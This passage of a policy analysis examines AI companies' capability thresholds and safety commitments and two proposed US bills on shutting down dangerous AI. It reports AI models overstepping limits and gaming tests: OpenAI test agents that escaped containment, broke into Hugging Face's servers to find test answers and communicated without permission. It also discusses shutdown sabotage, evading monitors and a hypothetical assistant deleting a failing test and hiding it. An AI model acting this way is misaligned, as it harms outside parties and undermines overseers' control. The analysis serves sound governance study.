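Koessler and colleagues also warn that a company judged on its risk estimates has an incentive to produce low ones. But a stated limit makes it harder for the company to decide, after seeing the result, that the risk was acceptable all along. Setting the limit involves value judgments, such as how to weigh possible harms against the model's benefits and how much safeguards may cost, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to make those judgments. It would be sensible for the legislature or regulator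 to publish the acceptable level of risk, and for technical staff to work out which capabilities would exceed it and revise their answer as evidence improves.

### Agreement without a shared forecast

If-then commitments appeal politically mainly because they offer a compromise to people with opposite forecasts. Suppose testing costs a company $5 million, and safeguards would cost another $200 million if a model crossed the tripwire. A sceptic who sees a 1 percent chance of crossing it expects the rule to cost $7 million. Someone who sees an 80 percent chance expects it to cost $165 million, but also expects to need the protection. Painter adds that such a rule shifts discussion from general intuitions about AI progress to particular threats, tests and responses.

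The rule can also change behaviour before anything crosses the tripwire. A company that expects a capability in two years knows which safeguards it will need by then. Painter reports that such policies have led companies to hire more security and safety staff, because their leaders realized that unfinished safety work might delay a new model. Painter is an interested party, since his organization helps companies write these policies, but the incentive he describes is plausible.

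However, the bargain only works if both sides trust the test. Sceptics must believe that it will not flag harmless models, and those worried about the risks must believe that it will not miss dangerous ones. Karnofsky accepts that the approach will probably never be cautious enough for some people who consider the risks huge and imminent, since no evaluation can fully rule out a capability. An agreed tripwire also offers little to people who doubt that anyone can usefully weigh the costs and benefits of a new technology in advance.

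An if-then rule also needs a default for unclear results. Anthropic (2026) had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. It reported that this mostly did not happen, partly because the thresholds proved "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models came close to some thresholds without clearly crossing them, and people who had agreed on what to do if a model became dangerous could still disagree about whether it had. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, which protects against risks from its own models but does little to convince other companies and governments.

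### When the threshold moves

A company that writes its own threshold can change it as its models approach it. Anthropic's policy once had one threshold for a model able to take over the whole job of an entry-level researcher who works for the company remotely, and a higher one for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the February 2026 version replaced both with a single threshold for a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic had previously used that as its working definition of the higher threshold. The change removed the lower threshold, along with Anthropic's promise to explain, on reaching it, how the company had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

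This design creates an incentive to make such changes. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. The company cited this as one reason for the rewrite, which Karnofsky led.

Some critics would go further and hold companies to the rules that people would have written several years ago. A cautious person writing a rule in 2020 might have called for a pause if an AI system appeared to deceive its developers or pretend to share their aims. Systems have since shown behaviour that looks like both. On this "retroactive" view, companies should now pause until safety researchers agree on what measures are needed. Debatable evidence would be enough, because the imagined rule would have covered systems that looked dangerous as well as those proven to be.

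However, nobody adopted the 2020 rule, so its supporters choose its wording today, knowing what models have done since. A sceptic could just as easily imagine a laxer one. Researchers have also learned things since 2020 that might justify a different threshold. Williams and Freund welcome continued revision for that reason, and think it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to maintain a promise it will not follow. The retroactive exercise is still a good way to detect drift. If a result that now seems routine would have alarmed people in 2020, someone should be able to explain what researchers have learned since.

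A binding rule can deal with much of this problem. The legislature can remove the company's control over the threshold and require an independent body to approve any changes and publish its reasons. It can also apply new thresholds only to models whose testing has not yet begun. A developer could still argue that a threshold was badly drawn, but could not change it to suit the model it was about to release.

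### Safeguards that do not exist yet

The "then" part may require something that nobody knows how to do. In 2023, Anthropic left its higher safety levels largely undefined, expecting to define them later. By 2026 it had concluded that some of the measures it had in mind might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. It cites RAND's judgment that protecting model weights against top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky also identifies a gap in methods for detecting and preventing a model's pursuit of power against its developers' wishes.

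In Karnofsky's design, a developer that lacks a required safeguard must wait until it exists. This requirement also gives researchers a reason to develop the safeguard. Anthropic says its policy drove the company to build better classifiers for blocking requests related to chemical and biological weapons. That goal was difficult but achievable. If a safeguard might take years to develop, the rule amounts to a long pause, and a company that pauses alone may fall behind. Karnofsky's 2024 paper addressed this risk with an "escape clause" that would let a company stop following its commitment if a competitor that had made no such commitment was close to building more capable models.

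An escape clause makes sense in a voluntary promise but would badly weaken a law, since every developer could point to a rival. If the law binds all domestic developers, they can no longer use each other as an excuse, though the worry about foreign rivals remains. The drafter should also state that the restriction stays in force while no adequate safeguard exists. Otherwise officials may feel pressure to accept whatever the developer has built. Painter describes a company of about 30 people that might have to halt its research and put everyone to work on security to meet an advanced standard. Public help with security could make a strict rule easier for small developers to follow.

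### Danger before release

A restriction triggered at release comes too late to prevent theft or harmful use inside the company. For automated AI research, the main concern is the developer's own use of the model. Karnofsky estimated in 2024 that the leading research teams had no more than a few hundred people each, and that a model able to replace them could be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands of people. AI research could therefore start to accelerate months before any customer had access to the model.

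This objection concerns where drafters place the trigger, which they can change. Karnofsky's example already covers storage and further development as well as release. The rule could require secure storage during training, monitoring before staff use the model for research, and protection against misuse before the public gets access. Each stage then needs its own test, because a result obtained just before release comes too late to trigger safeguards during training.

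Anthropic's first policy shows how testing during training can work. The company promised to test whenever "effective compute", the computing used in training adjusted for better methods, had grown fourfold. It aimed to set its warning threshold at one sixth of the level it considered dangerous. A model just under the threshold at one test would therefore reach at most two thirds of the dangerous level by the next, leaving time to stop. This margin assumes that ability grows with the computing spent on training. Because prompts and tools also affect ability, the rule needs fixed dates for retesting models that the company already uses.

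## What AI companies did when their own thresholds were reached

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have each had models that reached one of the company's own capability thresholds, or came so close that the company could not tell whether they had. Anthropic responded to the first such model with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than its earlier models had. It now calls its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 (known weapons) and CB-2 (new weapons). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical.

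| Case | Threshold written beforehand | Evidence | Response promised | Response made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 (ASL-3) | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed the safeguards | Resist persistent misuse and protect the weights from most non-state thieves | Release with classifiers, monitoring and over 100 security controls |
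| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 (High, biology) | Meaningfully helping a novice to create a known biological threat | No definitive evidence; OpenAI acted as a precaution | Adequate safeguards before release | Release with refusal training and monitoring |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 (High, cyber) | Breaking into well-defended systems through unknown flaws, or meaningfully helping with complex, stealthy intrusions | No definitive evidence; OpenAI acted as a precaution | Adequate safeguards before release | Release with monitoring and vetted access for advanced cyber work |
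| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 (Critical, cyber) | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance | Internal tests and expert assessments, then further tests | Stronger safeguards during development and before release | Pauses in internal work and some training; limits on the strongest cyber tools |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 (CB-1, not CB-2) | CB-1: significantly helping people with basic training to make known weapons. CB-2: replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Anthropic found that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2 | CB-1: maintain ASL-3 protections. CB-2: extend them to more uses | Release; CB-2 measures not required |

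### Safeguards before certainty

Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. For weapons, the test was how much more an attacker with money and up to a year, but no specialized expertise, could achieve with the model than with the online resources available in 2023.

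Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections when it launched the model. It had judged that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them but that a successor might. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started building the protections for that reason. Because they were ready when the evidence became unclear, Anthropic could activate them instead of delaying the release until it had a firm answer.

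The main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers that screened requests and answers and blocked a narrow range of weapons-related material. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably extract long chains of dangerous instructions. It accepted that someone might still obtain a single commonly available fact. It also paid outsiders to look for weaknesses and prepared to retrain the classifiers on any jailbreak they found.

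To protect the weights, Anthropic required two people to authorize access and began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Limiting the speed works because the weights are so large. If a model took up one terabyte and the limit were 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need more than a day to copy it, and monitoring staff might notice the traffic. Anthropic described its speed limits as preliminary.

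Anthropic also said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. In February 2026, it reported that its models in general passed most of the quick biology tests. It therefore could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the trial's results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available before such studies finished.

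Similarly, OpenAI twice treated a model as High without definitive evidence that it met the definition. In July 2025 it did so in biology for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. In February 2026 it did so in cyber for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that became its first release treated as High in that area. OpenAI had already been planning as though each new model could reach High in cyber.

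In these three cases the companies accepted a risk of false activation. They could do so because each restriction still allowed them to sell the model. A false activation might inconvenience a student by blocking a chemistry question, but suspending a release would have cut off the company's income from the product. The cases are good evidence that companies will add available safeguards on weak evidence, but we can infer little from them about what the same companies would do if the safeguards did not exist.

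### The work OpenAI paused over Astra

Astra was a harder test of OpenAI's commitment. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical cyber capability. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert judgment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes large advances in programming and cybersecurity. According to Security Buzz's *OpenAI Can't Rule Out Astra Has Reached Critical Cyber Capability*, OpenAI paused internal activities until it had stronger safeguards.

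On 18 August OpenAI announced a wider slowdown. For two weeks it had paused some of the reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well, meant to prepare its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first for any model. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers two days later.

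These pauses show that a company will sometimes stop valuable work before its evidence is conclusive. They are weaker evidence about thresholds, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both the preliminary evidence about Astra and the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents. The announcement does not separate their effects, so outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold alone would have led to the same slowdown.

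OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume. Its 2023 policy had allowed further development only of models whose risk was rated "high" or lower with safeguards in place, whereas the September announcement required stronger safeguards during development and before release. The two requirements could be consistent if the safeguards reduced the risk enough, but OpenAI judged whether they did.

OpenAI warned that the safeguards could mistake legitimate activity for misuse and interrupt tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A ChatGPT user might be asked to review the flagged action, but for a business using the model through its own software, the task would stop, so one mistaken flag could make a long automated job fail.

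### A negative finding under new wording

In September 2026, Opus 5.5 was found to have reached CB-1, which brought it under the protections that Anthropic already promised for models that could help people with basic training. The additional measures did not apply because the model fell short of CB-2, a result that depended on a definition Anthropic had rewritten four months earlier.

Under the February wording, a model crossed the threshold for new weapons if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, and the potential damage was far beyond that of COVID-19. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) carries the wording adopted on 26 May. The model must now be able to replace one of a small number (perhaps hundreds) of world-leading specialists, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy a weapon without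 recruiting one. The damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

The change lowers the required damage but raises the required level of ability. If a model greatly sped up a skilled team's work on a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but the team still needed a leading specialist for one step, the model would meet the February definition but not the May one. Anthropic said the new wording better tracked the threat it was worried about. The wording is also more precise, but that doesn't guarantee equal protection. Readers of the September finding therefore need to know which definition Anthropic applied.

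A positive CB-2 finding would also have required less of Anthropic than its 2025 policy had suggested. In 2025 the company expected its comparable threshold, which concerned help for state weapons programmes, to require ASL-4, the level of safeguards above ASL-3. From February 2026 it instead promised protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses, and policy recommendations on the most worrying threats. It moved the stronger security standard into recommendations for the whole industry.

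### From a pledge to pause to conditional delay

Anthropic's 2023 pledge, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its AI outgrew the company's ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. By 2025, the policy let Anthropic first use interim measures that gave the same assurance as the missing safeguards. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, depending on which safeguard was missing. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until it had met the ASL-3 security standard.

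Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced that structure when it took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund say Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. PC Gamer reports that Anthropic replaced explicit references to pausing with softer language, but the new policy does promise to "delay" development and deployment under certain conditions.

| Situation | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
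|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold | Act as though it has | Assess the risk in a published report |
| The safeguards are not ready | Interim measures, then withdrawal or deletion; pause training of equally capable models | Delay only for the most capable models, and only if Anthropic has a significant lead or its competitors have strong safety measures |
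| A competitor goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, while acknowledging the overall risk and pressing for regulation | No promise to delay; the board and an outside trust must approve a decision that relies heavily on competitors' risks |

Anthropic promises to delay only under two narrow conditions. Both apply to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines by their ability to accelerate AI research, so a model that crossed only the weapons threshold would not qualify. Anthropic must also have either clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor who has one, or soon will, can make a good case for its safety. The promise therefore does not apply if a careless competitor is close behind, which may be the most likely situation in a competitive industry.

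The treatment of doubt has also changed. Under version 2.2, uncertainty about a model's abilities meant more safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has a duty to delay only when there is clear or strong evidence about competitors, so the duty doesn't apply when their position is uncertain. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack enough information to determine whether one of these situations exists. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and by July the policy stated that it would "strongly consider" doing so to improve a model's safety, which still leaves each decision to Anthropic.

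Anthropic justified the change by arguing that one company's pause might leave the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead". The argument has some force, but it assumes that a careful company does more good by staying at the frontier than its own models do harm. Every leading company has a commercial reason to believe that about itself.

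### Clauses about competitors

Both companies had already reserved exceptions to their commitments before 2026. A footnote to Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its own requirements if another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic's reasoning was that its models would then add little further risk. The 2025 pledge to pause was therefore never unconditional, but the footnote covered only an exceptional case. Under the 2026 policy, any duty to delay depends on what competitors do.

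In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and that the same update had made testing for some kinds of political persuasion voluntary.

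OpenAI's clause is better drafted than Anthropic's footnote in one respect, because it applies only after a competitor has released a system, which outsiders can check. Anthropic's could apply when a competitor was merely about to cross a threshold. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is less useful, because once a competitor has released a dangerous system, OpenAI could argue that almost any weakening of its own safeguards adds little risk, and OpenAI would decide whether that was true.

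A competitor clause can also lead one company after another to relax its safeguards. Suppose company A relaxes its safeguards because company B has none. Company C can then cite both to justify relaxing its own, even though A's safeguards are still better than B's. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective limits how far each company can relax its safeguards, but it ties the minimum to the least careful competitor.

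### Two readings of the record

One reading is that the commitments worked. Anthropic says its policy led it to build the ASL-3 classifiers, and that some other companies adopted similar ones. Each of the first three cases ended with a safeguard on a released model, before anyone had proved that the model was dangerous. Williams and Freund stress that version 3.0 of the policy did not lower any of Anthropic's existing mitigations. That version also requires a report on the company's risks every three to six months.

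Many outsiders, however, think Anthropic broke its word. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some critics now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. On this view, a company keeps a voluntary commitment only while the burden is manageable. Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built and could provide at what it called reasonable cost, but withdrew from the commitments that could have stopped its work or required security that no company could achieve alone.

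The case of automated AI research fits the second reading best. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. Anthropic still published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for models well beyond Opus 4.5. But it removed a duty to justify its safeguards just as it was losing confidence that its models were exempt from that duty.

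The Astra case fits the first reading better than the second, because OpenAI gave up training time while its evidence was still preliminary. The example is limited because the wider training pause lasted two weeks and followed a serious incident. The Opus 5.5 case doesn't clearly support either reading. A negative finding might be correct, and the CB-1 protections remained in place, but Anthropic had set both the test and the definition.

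The two readings are compatible. In these cases the companies acted on uncertain evidence when a workable safeguard was available, and none stopped for long because a safeguard was missing. A law would add most when a safeguard is missing. It could also help when one is available, since it would bind developers that never made such promises, but the record gives less reason to expect resistance in that situation.

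It is harder to know how much the written thresholds influenced what the companies did. Anthropic and OpenAI might have built weapons classifiers anyway, to protect their reputations or satisfy customers. Anthropic says its policy spurred it to act. That is informative because its staff saw the decisions being made, but the company is also describing its own success. A comparison with a similar developer that had no such policy would be better evidence.

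### Who changed the rules, and when

Three of Anthropic's amendments came within about two weeks of a model release or finding to which they were relevant. On 14 May 2025, eight days before launching Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request it. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic removed the research threshold 14 days after the finding on Opus 4.6. Its new weapons threshold took effect 14 days before the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

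Anthropic published a reason each time. For the insider change, it argued that the weapons danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. Few employees could steal the weights, it said, so they added little to that risk. The argument is reasonable, although a thief who published the weights would also give many people an unguarded model. Because of the timing, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic was correcting its policy or backing away from a commitment. The timing does not prove a bad motive, since a company is most likely to notice faults in its policy while preparing for a release.

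Some amendments were clearly needed. Anthropic found that its methods could not confidently measure the sixfold safety margin in its first policy. Its threshold for accelerated AI research has also been hard to define. By July 2026 the company had clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to leave the overall pace unchanged. The overall pace is a reasonable sign of runaway acceleration, but measuring it would not identify a company that had come to depend heavily on AI systems to do its research without moving any faster.

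A binding rule therefore needs a way to correct a flawed threshold without letting developers avoid restrictions that should apply. One option is to require the developer to assess its next model under both the old and new wording and publish both results. If they differ, the stricter result should apply until an independent body approves the change. This would have been useful when Anthropic amended its weapons threshold, because the amendment loosened the threshold in one respect and tightened it in another, and nobody could tell from the text alone whether it was stricter overall.

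The rule should also separate the people who apply a threshold from those who propose changes to it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, do both. The board approves amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an external body, but the trust cannot veto them. In April 2026, Anthropic let the trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Letting such a body veto weaker thresholds would be a modest next step for a company, but a statute should give that power to a body the developer did not create.

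If legislators want to let a developer weaken its safeguards because of a competitor's conduct, the regulator should decide whether that conduct justifies it, using conditions at least as strict as OpenAI's. Otherwise the developer would judge both its competitor's safeguards and whether it may weaken its own. Under the company policies, the companies make that judgment themselves, even where governments have begun to legislate. OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework* for models covered by the EU's AI Act, but it continues to develop its separate Preparedness Framework as its own approach.

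In 2025 Anthropic promised to publish changes to its policy before they took effect. Since version 3.0 of the policy, it has promised to publish them on or before the effective date, so a change can now apply on the day the public first sees it. A statute could require 60 days' notice for any change that weakens a threshold or safeguard, while letting stricter changes apply immediately. That rule would have kept Anthropic's insider change from applying to Opus 4 at launch and its new weapons threshold from applying to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

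## Tying a restriction to an incident or a risk of harm

Neither of the two House bills of July 2026 uses capability thresholds. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government act after certain events, most of which need not hurt anyone, so an order could still come before a disaster. The FRONTIER Act would let the government act before harm occurs, but only when a model poses a danger of harm on a scale that few accidents reach.

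### Incidents under the Kill Switch Act

In the text that Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the government may issue an order only once a "covered incident" has occurred. Four kinds of event qualify, provided they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with it
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
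- a system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the item on unintended conduct sets a minimum amount of harm. The item on sabotage doesn't specify who must commit it, so blocking a shutdown would seem to qualify whether an AI system, an employee or a hacker did it.

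Loss of control is the broadest item. The bill gives serious examples, such as a system that disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure, changes its own safety restrictions or gains unauthorized access to its own weights, but the item isn't limited to them. If a customer asks a programming assistant to fix a faulty program and the assistant deletes the test that exposes the fault, it has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended. If it also hides the deletion from a monitoring tool, it meets the concealment item too. The bill doesn't generally require an incident to be serious, only that the order be proportionate to the incident's "nature and immediacy". A developer facing an order over a trivial incident would therefore mostly have to argue that the order was disproportionate.

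### Imminent catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte's bill, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, first defines a "catastrophic risk". This is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. All the harm must arise from one incident, in which the model does at least one of the following:

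- gives help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The bill defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster is not close. A model on sale today would qualify if it gave terrorists a material chance of a successful attack next year. Under this reading, the Secretary of Commerce could act against any sufficiently dangerous model with poor safeguards. A court might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and require a disaster that is about to happen, in which case the power might be available for only a few days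 before an attack. The summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan repeats the definition without clarifying which reading is correct.

"Material" is also open to dispute, because the bill doesn't specify a probability. One official might treat a 1 percent chance of disaster as material, while another might require 20 percent. A drafter could give a range, or at least require the finding to include the estimated probability.

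The definition excludes risks from information that is already available in similar form, but only if people can get it from "a source other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. Had the definition applied in the dispute over Fable 5 in June, Anthropic's result that eight other models could reproduce the demonstration would not have met this condition. Anthropic could still have argued that Fable would not contribute materially to any harm, or that the software flaws involved were already public.

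The bills also count harm differently. If a runaway system shut down online shops and cost them $300 million in sales, the loss would probably count as "economic damage" under the Kill Switch Act. Lost sales are harder to describe as damage to property, which the FRONTIER Act requires. That bill includes intangible property, such as data, but excludes a fall in a company's share value. The FRONTIER Act also counts serious injuries, whereas the Kill Switch Act's minimum counts only deaths and economic damage.

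### A past event or a forecast

The table applies the plain wording of both definitions to four invented cases, assuming that each bill covers the developer.

| Case | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Tests show that a model on sale can coach a novice through making a biological weapon, but nobody has tried | No order, because no listed event has occurred | Order possible |
| A model blocks a shutdown instruction for an hour and harms nobody | Order possible | Order possible only if the Secretary also finds a risk of harm above the minimum |
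| A trading system runs out of control and loses $300 million, and the developer repairs it the next day | Order possible even after the repair | No order unless a danger of losses above $1 billion remains |
| Criminals use a model to commit 40 separate thefts of $50 million each | Uncertain, since each theft is below $100 million but together they cost $2 billion | No order unless one incident could exceed $1 billion |

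Officials can usually establish a past event more easily than a future danger. They can examine the system's records, and the developer can show if officials have misread them. A forecast of disaster is harder to refute, which makes it more useful to an official who wants to restrict a company for some other reason. Requiring an incident should therefore prevent some false activations, although the broad definition of loss of control removes part of that protection.

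An incident trigger comes too late if the first incident is itself the catastrophe. A system that is escaping its developer's control may well show small warning signs first, such as resisting a shutdown or evading a monitor, and the Kill Switch Act would let the government act on them. A model that helps a terrorist make a weapon may show no such signs, because it is obeying its user and working as usual. Incident triggers are therefore better suited to loss of control than to misuse by people.

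The wording "has occurred" also creates a problem after the danger has passed, because it still allows an order. The Kill Switch Act sets no deadline between an incident and an order, so the Secretary of Homeland Security could act on an event from a year earlier, provided the order was proportionate. Under the FRONTIER Act, a past incident is only evidence of what might happen next. If the developer has removed the danger, the Secretary of Commerce has no ground for an order.

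A rule could combine the two triggers. A listed incident could permit a restriction for, say, 30 days, after which officials would have to show a continuing risk. Officials could also impose a restriction without an incident if they showed the risk first. This would cover the biological weapon in the first row of the table and still allow a quick response to a blocked shutdown.

### The breach of Hugging Face

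In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and tried to keep them off the internet. The models reached the internet anyway, and from 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's live systems to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never planned to release did most of this, and the models obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also copied some private test data to a public page.

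Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its systems and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. Its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July.

No court has interpreted either definition, so whether the bills would have covered the breach depends on how one reads the wording.

On one reading, the breach falls outside the Kill Switch Act because the models were taking a test. The Act excludes "structured testing" from its definitions of a covered incident and of loss of control. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the exclusion and notes that the breach began inside a test. The models may not have pursued an unintended goal either. OpenAI (2026) initially described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute,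 a think tank that generally favours light regulation, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that by most accounts the system "was directed to do something, and then did it".

The opposing reading is that the exclusion protects tests, and Hugging Face was not part of a test. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in "a controlled environment", which the models had left. The bill does not define "other structured testing", but it would be strange if the phrase covered an attack on a company that had not agreed to take part. OpenAI also concluded in August that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and started seeking access that might help the group.

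Earlier events also support this reading. The research model's agents first communicated without permission and reached the internet during training in May and June, weeks before the breach. Training is arguably not testing, so those episodes might already have counted as covered incidents.

The sponsors clearly believed that their bill dealt with the breach. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as addressing "the problems caused by" the breach. But the same sentence refers to future incidents in which a "deployed" model goes rogue, and OpenAI had not deployed the model that did most of the damage. A court would also give more weight to the bill's text than to a press release.

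It is unclear whether the bill covers unreleased models. Broadband Breakfast reads it as covering only systems that a company offers to others. But the text could be read more widely, because that condition is in the definition of a covered company, while a covered system is defined only by the cost of its computing. OpenAI could qualify as a covered company through its commercial products. The research model, which OpenAI described as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, would then be covered if its computing had cost more than $100 million.

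The revenue test is also a problem because it is based on what a company earned from the technology in the previous calendar year. If each model counts as a separate technology, no model could meet the test in its first calendar year on the market, when it is likely to be the company's most capable product. The problem is much smaller if the technology is the whole line of models behind a service such as ChatGPT.

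The reading that includes the breach better fits the purpose of the exclusion, which is to let developers provoke bad behaviour in the laboratory without risking a shutdown order each time they succeed. That purpose no longer applies once a model attacks an outsider. But OpenAI could make a respectable argument for the other reading, and a court might need weeks to decide. A drafter could avoid the dispute by excluding a test only while its effects stay within systems whose owners have agreed to the test.

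The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has no exclusion for testing, and it covers a model's development and internal use as well as its release. The breach also fits the kinds of conduct the Act lists, since it was a cyberattack that no human directed and the models had evaded OpenAI's control. It is unclear whether the harm was large enough to qualify.

Nobody died, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests property damage near $1 billion. But the minimum applies to the harm that a model might do, so the Secretary would have needed to find a foreseeable and material risk that one incident would pass it.

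There is a good case that no such risk existed. The models were seeking test answers, which they could get without destroying anything. In a July report by Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical review, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The timing also weakens the case for an emergency order. By the time the public knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, OpenAI had begun stopping the tests, and it later deactivated the research model. A Secretary acting in late July would have had to explain what danger remained.

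The opposing argument is based on what the models were able and willing to do. By 12 July they had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers, and some had carried on after reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized. Models that would go this far for a test score might do far more damage if they were as persistent inside a bank or hospital network. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and accepted that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed.

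This argument justifies an investigation, but less clearly an emergency order. It shows that the models could break into important systems, while the bill requires a material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. To show that risk, the Secretary would have needed evidence about which other systems the models could reach and what they would probably do there. On the public facts, the threshold would not have ruled out an order, but the developer would have had a serious objection to one.

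### What officials could have known before July

An order in late July would have achieved little because OpenAI was already containing the models. Thierer told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a power immediately against a cyber intrusion. His point is persuasive for the breach itself, which went from first entry to administrator-level access in about a day.

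It is less persuasive for the weeks before. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw unauthorized messages between agents and forbidden internet access. When heavy agent activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it did not know how significant the messages were. They fixed some weaknesses and let the tests resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Much of this history comes from OpenAI's own report. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

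Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must report a loss of control within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has happened. If the facts known in late May were enough, Commerce would have received a report by early June, more than five weeks before the breach. The Kill Switch Act allows 15 days. If the incident counted despite that Act's exclusion for testing, the report would have been due in mid-June, which would also have left time to act before the breach.

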